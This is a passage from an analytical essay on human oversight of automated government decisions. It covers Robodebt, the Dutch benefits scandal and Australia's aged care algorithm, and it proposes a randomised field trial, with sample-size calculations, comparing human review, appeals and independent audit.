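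Requests for review rose quickly, from 170 in the whole of the financial year 2024–25 to 989 under the new system by June 2026, according to HelloCare (2026). The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that only 24 of the first 181 completed reviews, or 13%, led to a different decision. By July, according to Aged Care Guide's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*, reviewers had changed 132 decisions and upheld 92, a change rate of 59%. Another 215 people had withdrawn their requests. Neither percentage is an error rate for the whole system, because people who ask for a review are more likely than others to have a good case.

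The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, published a report on the system on 26 October 2026. He concluded that the department had run it unreasonably and "did not, and may still not, understand" key parts of its own legal framework, according to Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*. SocialMag describes one complaint from the report, about a mother with a progressive neurological disease who faced a wait of ten to eleven months despite considerable needs. Anderson also criticised the department for making too little use of complaints to find faults and for not explaining its calculations. UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair* adds that the department had not acted on the Robodebt commission's recommendations about transparency.

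The Ombudsman did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically accurate, so nobody yet knows how many people it has harmed. Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms* puts the number of people who have died while waiting for care above 6,400, but these deaths cannot all be attributed to the algorithm, because the length of the queue also depends on how much care the government funds and how much providers can supply. A fairer algorithm would change who waits longest but might not shorten the queue.

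On 2 July 2026, the Senate passed a bill to restore the override, despite opposition from the governing Labor Party (Egan, 2026, *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*). The bill would let a qualified assessor overturn a result that underestimated someone's needs or priority (Aged Care Insite, *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*). It had not become law by 26 November, when a Senate committee again asked the government to change the law (Cedar News, 2026, *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed*).

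The government prefers a separate review for exceptional circumstances, which it expects to start in January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). The Ombudsman doubts that this will be enough. Assessors who visit older people at home would still be unable to correct mistakes they can see.

### People who knew and could not stop it

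Many people inside these institutions knew of the faults before they came to light, which suggests that the institutions did not go wrong because nobody was thinking. In Australia, government lawyers advised in 2014 that income averaging did not comply with the law. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer who saw how it affected people's debts, warned her superiors in 2017. A private law firm told the department in a 2018 draft opinion that the averaging was unlawful, and the department never asked for a final version. In the Netherlands, Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser to the tax administration, wrote in March 2017 that it had wronged a group of parents and should compensate them, but the administration set her memo aside.

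The aged care assessors noticed problems too. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA to spend $18m on review of controversial assessment algorithm* reports that an official told senators the assessors' most common complaint was that they could not override the result. These people asked whether a rule or a result was right, but they lacked the power to act on the answer. They do not fit Arendt's picture of officials who fail to think.

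Having people in the process did not reliably help either. In the first phase of Robodebt, before the automated system started, staff did the averaging by hand. Dutch officials examined the risky applications individually and still demanded repayment of whole years of benefits. Participants in the die-roll experiments who refused to cheat gave up only a few cents, whereas an official who refuses an instruction may lose her job. Staff may therefore refuse less often than such experiments suggest.

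The burden of proof may explain more. In all three debt schemes, the agency could act on a suspicion unless the person disproved it with old payslips, childcare receipts or an answer within ten days. Losing a document therefore had the same result as committing fraud. A different rule could have prevented much of the harm without putting a human in charge of each decision. If the Australian system had needed fortnightly figures from the employer before issuing a debt, averaging would only have raised questions to follow up.

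A successful appeal also helped only the person who brought it, because the tribunal that heard welfare appeals could do nothing about other people's debts. From March 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal, held in several cases that averaging could not prove a debt. The department accepted his decisions for those individuals and did not appeal, so no court had to rule on the method and other people kept receiving notices. The department stopped relying on averaging alone only in November 2019, when it was about to lose a test case in the Federal Court.

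Dutch parents had a court that could have changed the rule for everyone, but it upheld the all-or-nothing reading until October 2019. Its judges considered individual cases, with lawyers in front of them, and still confirmed the demands. This counts against the idea that human judgement at the appeal stage makes up for its absence earlier.

Political and financial pressures made all of this harder to correct. Robodebt's expected savings were already in the Australian budget, so abandoning the scheme would have left a gap. The Dutch parliament had demanded tougher action after a Bulgarian gang defrauded the benefits system in 2013. In Michigan, the agency received more money when it found fraud than when it found an honest error, because it collected penalties as well as repayments.

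Despite these explanations, automation was still partly to blame, because it allowed a bad rule to reach far more people. When an official had to obtain payslips before raising a debt, the time this took limited how many people the department could pursue, whatever she thought of the policy. At its height, Robodebt sent as many letters in a week as staff had once handled in a year. Automation had removed a practical limit rather than a moral one, but the effect on the people who received the letters was the same. Köbis and colleagues expect a similar effect from AI agents, which could increase the total amount of cheating simply by making delegation easier.

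Their findings about vague goals fit these cases less well. Robodebt's rule was explicit, and anybody who read it could see that it treated uneven earnings as even. Officials preserved their deniability in other ways, such as leaving legal advice in draft. Requiring explicit rules would therefore help only if somebody outside the agency could read them and had the power to object.

Inquiries mostly examine disasters, so comparing them cannot show how often automation goes wrong. Automation has been more successful in Pennsylvania, which uses the kind of automatic record clearing that the legal scholar Colleen Chien has argued for. Under its 2018 Clean Slate law, the state seals some old criminal records without anyone having to apply, so most employers and landlords can no longer see them. The automated searches began in June 2019, and within about a year the state had sealed more than 30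 million cases belonging to over a million people, without a judge considering each one.

The program shared some of the features that made the other schemes dangerous, including official records of uneven quality and decisions on a huge scale. But the state did the paperwork, and anyone the program missed could still petition a court, so being missed left them no worse off than before. The legislature's one serious mistake was to exclude people with unpaid court fines from the original law, which kept many poor people's convictions visible. Legal aid lawyers pointed this out, and the legislature removed the exclusion in 2020.

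## What evidence would test whether human reflection is needed

Robodebt and Pennsylvania's record clearing both produced decisions that no person had considered. Robodebt was a disaster and the record clearing was largely a success, but they differed in so many other ways that comparing them can't show what human judgement would have added. A proper test would change the part people play in decisions and keep everything else the same. People on each side of the question would also need to make a prediction that could turn out to be false.

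### Predictions that could fail

People who want a human to judge every serious decision usually expect that person to notice facts a program misses and to explain the result better. Those expectations would be wrong if officials with plenty of time for each file caught no more errors than a good audit did, and tribunal members found the officials' explanations no more convincing than the program's. Some arguments for human judgement don't depend on these expectations. Susienka would object to a program sentencing a burglar even if it never made a mistake, so error rates can't count against her argument.

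People who think institutions need reflective officials expect staff to report bad rules as well as bad notices, and expect agencies to change those rules sooner as a result. Their view would be weaker if officials who could report a problem saw dozens of back-pay cases and told nobody, or if auditors found the problem just as quickly.

The system-level view predicts that audits and easy appeals will work at least as well as having an official read every file, even for people who never complain. That prediction would fail if an audited program kept missing unusual cases that an official would have spotted, or if claimants could not get an answer about their own case. The structural version makes a riskier prediction, that results will be just as good when a program does the auditing. Researchers could test this by assigning half of the audits to people and half to a program, then comparing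 the results.

### The part no experiment can settle

The constitutive claim is that an institution gives no real account of a decision unless someone has reflected on it. No finding about errors, speed or ratings can settle this claim. Suppose judges in an experiment rated explanations of notices nobody had read as highly as explanations of carefully considered ones. A defender of the claim could fairly reply that an explanation, like a forged signature, can look perfect without being real.

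An argument could settle whether accountability needs human reflection by establishing whether a justification has to report reasons that somebody had at the time. Forums such as inquiries often demand explanations for things nobody had a reason for. Suppose a footbridge collapses because a council accidentally left it off the inspection list. An inquiry asks why nobody inspected the bridge, an engineer explains how the council compiles the list, and the council compensates the injured and changes its procedure. If the inquiry got a full account, accountability can't require anyone to have thought about the particular matter beforehand.

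A defender of the constitutive claim must say that the inquiry got less than a full account, or explain why a debt notice is different. Perhaps the notice needs a reason because it demanded money from a particular woman, whereas the council only failed to act. Critics could answer that the parking fine is also a demand, and the council seems able to justify it completely by pointing to its charges. Both examples still involve some reflection, by the engineer, the inquiry and the councillors. To defeat the broader claim that accountability needs reflection somewhere, critics would have to find a convincing case of accountability with no reflection on either side.

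Experiments can still test whether officials who have considered a case give the reasons they really acted on when they explain the decision later. The claim that human reflection is needed is attractive partly because people assume they do. If they often don't, many human decisions fall short of that standard too.

### A field trial

An agency like the one that billed the care worker could test the instrumental claim. Researchers would assign its overpayment cases at random to four arrangements:

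- **Automatic decision with appeal.** No official looks at the case unless the claimant objects.
- **Approval by a named official.** An official sees the program's figure and must approve the notice, which carries her name.
- **Reasons first.** An official reads the file and writes down whether there is a debt, and why, before she sees the program's figure.
- **Automatic decision with independent audit.** The notice goes out unread, but outside auditors check a random sample every week and can order the agency to change a rule.

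Claimants in all four groups would keep their right to appeal. Each official would work under only one arrangement, because someone who had learned to write reasons first might keep doing so after switching to another.

The agency would have to run each arrangement properly. Liming Zhu's slides from Australia's national science agency, *Innovation in Automated and AI-Driven Decision Making*, list safeguards that exist but don't work: human review that nobody evaluates for effectiveness, a named person with no real control, an appeal system with too many appeals, and audits that lead to no redress. A trial of versions this weak would provide little evidence for or against any of the views. The officials would need access to payslips, enough time and the power to cancel a notice.

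To measure how many mistakes people catch, the researchers would plant some, for example by altering a file so that the program counts autumn wages in March. *Human review*, from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, suggests a similar check. Its options for organisations include "mystery shopping", which means giving reviewers deliberately misleading information to check that human input is meaningful. After the officials or auditors had a chance to catch the errors, the agency would hold back every altered file, restore the data and send the claimant only a correct notice.

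But claimants can't appeal against a notice they never receive, so researchers can't use planted errors to measure how well appeals work. They would need the agency's own mistakes. They could take a random sample of notices from every group, suspend collection of those debts, wait until the 28 days had passed, and then have experts read the files and correct whatever was still wrong. The researchers could then compare all four arrangements fairly, though they would have fewer errors to count. If 2% of notices were wrong, the experts would find only about 100 in 5,000 files.

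The law also affects where the trial could take place. According to Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM*, ad hoc spot checks do not count as meaningful human involvement under the British regulator's draft guidance. Auditing a sample therefore leaves the other decisions solely automated. A British agency could run both automatic arrangements with the required safeguards, but an EU agency would probably need a national law authorising them.

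### What to measure and what each view expects

| Outcome | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Errors found | The share of planted errors that someone stops, and the share of correct notices that someone stops by mistake |
| Time to correction | Days until the agency corrects the notice, and days until it corrects the rule for everyone |
| Unforeseen cases | The share of unusual cases, devised by welfare advisers, that someone refers for a decision on the rule itself |
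| Quality of the account | Marks from former tribunal members, who read the agency's answers to fixed questions without knowing which arrangement produced them |
| Sanctions | What consequences a forum imposes, and whether they fall on the people who had control |
| Ability to contest | The share of claimants who can say why they got a notice and how to challenge it, and the share with good cases who succeed |

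It would be hard to keep the former tribunal members from guessing the arrangement. If an answer mentions that the official phoned the employer, they will know that a person read the file. An editor could put every answer into a standard form, but this might remove some of what made it good.

The account given for a decision should also be true. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers ignored middling risk scores and paid attention to very high or low ones. When they disagreed with a score, they argued that the algorithm put too much emphasis on historical data and certain risk factors. Transcripts like these would let researchers compare an official's later explanation with what she said at the time. Researchers could test a program's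 account by changing the fact the program supposedly relied on and seeing whether the result changed.

More sanctions would not necessarily mean more accountability, since some might fall on "moral crumple zones", people who are blamed for failures they had little control over. A trial lasting a few months would probably also produce too few sanctions for a statistical comparison.

The three main views predict different results for the four arrangements.

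| Arrangement | A person must judge each case | Institutions need reflective officials | Judgement about the system is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic with appeal | Many errors stand, and the agency explains them poorly | Claimants win appeals, but the bad rule survives | Appeals fix individual errors, but shared faults last longer |
| Named official | Officials catch more than appeals do, but less than if they wrote reasons first | Officials report some bad rules if managers listen | Officials catch few extra errors and take the blame for the rest |
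| Reasons first | Officials catch the most unforeseen cases and give the best accounts | Officials report the most bad rules, and the agency changes them soonest | Officials catch some extra errors but stop more correct notices |
| Automatic with audit | Auditors miss unusual cases, and accounts are poor | Auditors find faults in the program but overlook unfair rules | The agency corrects shared faults soonest, and its accounts are as good as any |

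The most informative comparison is between having officials write their reasons first and independent audit, because these are the strongest forms of case-level and system-level judgement. The results could well be mixed. If officials referred far more of the welfare advisers' unusual cases while auditors corrected ordinary errors faster, the agency would have good reason to use both.

The trial as described would not show whether officials refuse wrongful orders. Researchers could add a planted instruction, such as counting a disability payment as income when the law excludes it, and hold back every notice it affected. They would record how many officials objected, how soon, and whether anyone with power over the rule heard about it. An ethics committee would have to approve deceiving the staff. Officials might still respond differently to a clerical instruction than to an order from a minister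 who could end their careers.

### How many errors and files the trial needs

Suppose officials who simply approve notices find 50% of the planted errors, and the researchers want to be able to detect a rise to 60% among those who write reasons first. By convention, they accept a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none (in either direction) and want an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of this size. The number of planted errors they need in each group is

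n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.55 × 0.45) + 0.842 × √(0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4)]² ÷ 0.10² ≈ 388

The 1.96 and 0.842 come from the chosen 5% and 80%, 0.55 is the average of the two detection rates, and 0.10 is the difference between them.

This formula treats each error as a separate piece of evidence. But some officials catch more errors than others, so 20 errors seen by the same person give the researchers less information than 20 seen by different people. The intraclass correlation measures how alike one official's results are. If it is 0.05 and each official sees 20 planted errors, the researchers must multiply the sample size by 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.05, or 1.95. Each group then needs about 757 errors and 38 officials.

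Officials would become suspicious if too many files were wrong. If the researchers planted errors in 2% of files, each group would need about 37,850 files, or roughly 1,000 for each official. At ten minutes a file, each official would need about 21 eight-hour days to review them. The four groups would need about 151,400 files in total, which a scheme as large as Robodebt would have produced in about eight weeks.

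The correlation of 0.05 is an assumption. American bail judges differed greatly in how well they overruled an algorithm, so benefits officials might vary more than it implies. If the correlation were 0.15, each group would need about 1,494 planted errors and 75 officials. A small pilot could estimate the correlation before the agency committed to a full trial.

The type of error matters as much as the number. Auditors who check a small sample can trace errors that share a cause but will miss most of those that don't, so whoever chose the planted errors could decide the trial's result in advance. The researchers should base the mix of errors on mistakes that tribunals have corrected, and publish it in sealed or encrypted form before the trial so that nobody can change it later.

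### The trials that come closest

Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, ran an experiment in Peru's environmental enforcement agency. Some legal analysts received cases chosen by their managers, while others received lists from an algorithm that balanced workloads and prioritized cases at risk of expiring. The data cover 1,405 cases and 95 analysts. Analysts whose cases came from the algorithm were about five percentage points less likely to finish a case on time than the control group, which finished about 40% of its cases on time. Fines, appeals and appeal outcomes did not differ detectably.

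Managers seem to have done better because they gave complex cases to experienced analysts. The algorithm had no data on how well analysts wrote or coped with pressure. This supports the view that people know things about an institution that its records omit. Ferreira and Cermeño León cite comparable evidence from tax audits in Senegal and environmental inspections in India. However, the algorithm only assigned the cases, and analysts still decided every one. The agency had also just hired dozens of temporary staff, which probably made the managers' knowledge unusually valuable.

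The closest trial in a court took place in Dane County, Wisconsin. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,891 first-arrest cases in which chance determined whether the judge saw a program's recommendation about cash bail. Seeing the recommendation made the judge agree with it about 5.6 percentage points more often but did not reduce the rate of wrong decisions. The program alone would have done worse than the judge, mainly because it would have demanded cash bail from more people who would not have reoffended. The results are interim, and the researchers present them as an illustration of their method.

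Their method deals with a problem in most research on such decisions. If a judge demands bail, nobody can see what the defendant would have done if released without bail. Suppose 70 of every 100 defendants would stay out of trouble if released this way. Random assignment makes that number the same, on average, whether or not the judge sees the recommendation. If the judge rightly releases 55 of the 70 without the recommendation and 58 with it, needless demands for bail must have fallen from 15 to 12. The researchers can calculate the fall of three without knowing that the total is 70. For the program acting alone, they can work out only a range, because it never decided a case. Studies that plant errors avoid this difficulty, since the researchers know the right answer from the start.

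Grimon and Mills, in *Better Together?*, measured harm directly in a randomised trial with a sample of 4,681. Giving child protection workers access to an algorithm reduced hospital admissions for child injuries by 29%, compared with workers who decided without it. This is impressive evidence for advisory systems, but none of these three trials tested a program that decided cases alone, and none had anyone rate how well the institution could account for its decisions.

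Agencies could make such comparisons routine. In *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State*, Engstrom and Ho (2020) propose "prospective benchmarking", in which an agency that adopts an AI tool has people decide a random set of cases without it. The agency can then see where the tool performs badly, whether its performance changes over time, and whether officials who use it merely agree with it. The practice also helps some staff stay skilled at deciding cases themselves.

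Engstrom and Ho acknowledge that staff who have worked with a tool may come to look only for the problems it flags, in which case their agreement with it would prove little. They suggest including people who learned the job before the tool arrived. Staff who fear for their jobs might also work unusually hard on the cases kept for people, though Engstrom and Ho think the extra discoveries could help improve the tool.

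### Designs without randomisation

*Staggered introduction* is the easiest alternative, because large agencies rarely automate every office on the same day. Suppose wrong notices fall from 30 to 20 per 1,000 in offices that automate in January, and from 30 to 26 in offices that have not yet automated. The rate in the January offices would probably have fallen by about four per 1,000 anyway, so the estimated effect of automation is the remaining six.

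This estimate is misleading if the early offices were already improving faster. Engstrom and Ho describe how the US Social Security Administration compared branches that volunteered to use a tool for grouping similar cases with branches that refused. The branches that volunteered may have had more committed managers, who would have reduced errors even without the tool. The agency could solve this by drawing lots to decide which offices get the tool first.

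One test would *compare jurisdictions* with different laws on automated decisions. Since February 2026, Britain has generally allowed solely automated decisions with safeguards, while the EU still restricts them. Researchers could follow similar agencies in Britain and the EU before and after the change. But a government that relaxes its rule may also be cutting staff or buying better software, which would make the law's effect hard to isolate. A formal requirement for human review also doesn't guarantee that any takes place.

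Daly's *Accountable Automated Decision-making* describes a Canadian federal directive under which departments answer a questionnaire about each automated system. The answers place the system at one of four impact levels, and a person must make the final decision where the impact is high. Researchers could compare systems just above the threshold for human decisions with systems just below it, which should otherwise be similar. But departments could understate a system's impact to stay below the threshold, and there may be too few systems near it. Daly also notes that a scheme like Robodebt might not have counted as high-impact, because its effects were reversible.

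*Tribunal reversal rates* are easy to obtain but especially easy to misread. Suppose two agencies each send 1,000 wrong notices, and the tribunal always decides correctly. The first agency lets claimants appeal by phone. 500 people with wrong notices and 1,500 with correct ones appeal, so the tribunal reverses 25% of the decisions it hears. The second agency requires old payslips for an appeal. Only 150 people with wrong notices and 50 with correct ones appeal, so the tribunal reverses 75%. The second agency looks three times as bad, although both made the same number of errors. Appeals corrected 500 of the first agency's errors and only 150 of the second's.

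People who benefit from a mistake don't appeal. Agencies may also choose which decisions courts are likely to see. Engstrom and Ho report from interviews that some American officials deliberately tried out AI where courts would be unlikely to examine it. Daly explains that in Canada's visa system, a program approves simple applications and sends harder ones to officers. Officers who see only difficult files may become stricter, but a court reviewing one refusal would have no record of that change.

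How carefully people review a decision can also depend on the result. ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* gives the example of a hiring manager who carefully considers the successful candidate but rejects another with a click because of a low automated score. A researcher who examined only successful applications would conclude that human review was thorough. The remedy is to check a random sample of decisions that nobody challenged, including favourable ones.

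### What agencies disclose and what they would have to record

Researchers can make these comparisons only if they know which decisions are automated. In October 2025, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) searched the websites of 23 federal agencies that had legal authority to automate decisions. *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act* describes what the OAIC found in the information that agencies must publish about their work.

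| What the agency published | Number of agencies |
|---|---|
| That it used automated decision-making | 4 |
| A reference to automated decision-making, without confirming that it used it | 9 |
| No mention of it | 10 |

Other evidence suggested that two of the agencies that had not disclosed automating decisions were probably doing so. The OAIC could not tell whether the remaining 17 were. None of the 23 had published a policy on when and how it automated decisions, though one mentioned having such a policy. Another agency stated that it did not use AI in decisions without human oversight, but this statement did not cover simpler programs. The OAIC found from other documents that the agency used such a program to calculate fees.

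These figures don't prove that 17 agencies were hiding something, because an agency may have the authority to automate decisions and never use it. The OAIC also relied on a few simple searches that an ordinary person could do, rather than asking the agencies, and for most of them the searches did not show whether they automated decisions. If the care worker's notice had come from one of those agencies, she might not have known there was a program to complain about.

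Disclosure of automated decisions in Australia should improve. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner has proposed revised guidance on what agencies should publish, according to the Attorney-General's Department. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by Australian privacy law must disclose in their privacy policies when a program makes or substantially shapes decisions that significantly affect people, according to Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' articles. But a privacy policy won't show whether anyone catches the program's mistakes. An audit proposed in the Australian National Audit Office's *Management of automated decision-making* would come closer, by examining how effectively the country's main benefits agency manages its automated decisions.

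The ICO expects organisations to record when and why reviewers overrule a program, how they choose samples for testing, and how many errors they will tolerate. To test the competing views, an institution would need to keep:

- the data, rule and version of the program behind each decision
- what the reviewer saw, how long she spent and how many other files she had that day
- each decision to overrule the program, with her reasons
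- every objection, including those that claimants withdrew or the agency settled before a hearing
- the cause of each error, when staff corrected it, and whether they looked for other people it affected
- the results of random checks on decisions that nobody challenged

Few agencies are likely to do all this voluntarily. Engstrom and Ho observe that agencies have little incentive to find out when an AI tool has gone wrong and may prefer to publicise successes. They suggest that legislators could require benchmarking, or that courts could treat decisions made with an unbenchmarked system as arbitrary and set them aside.
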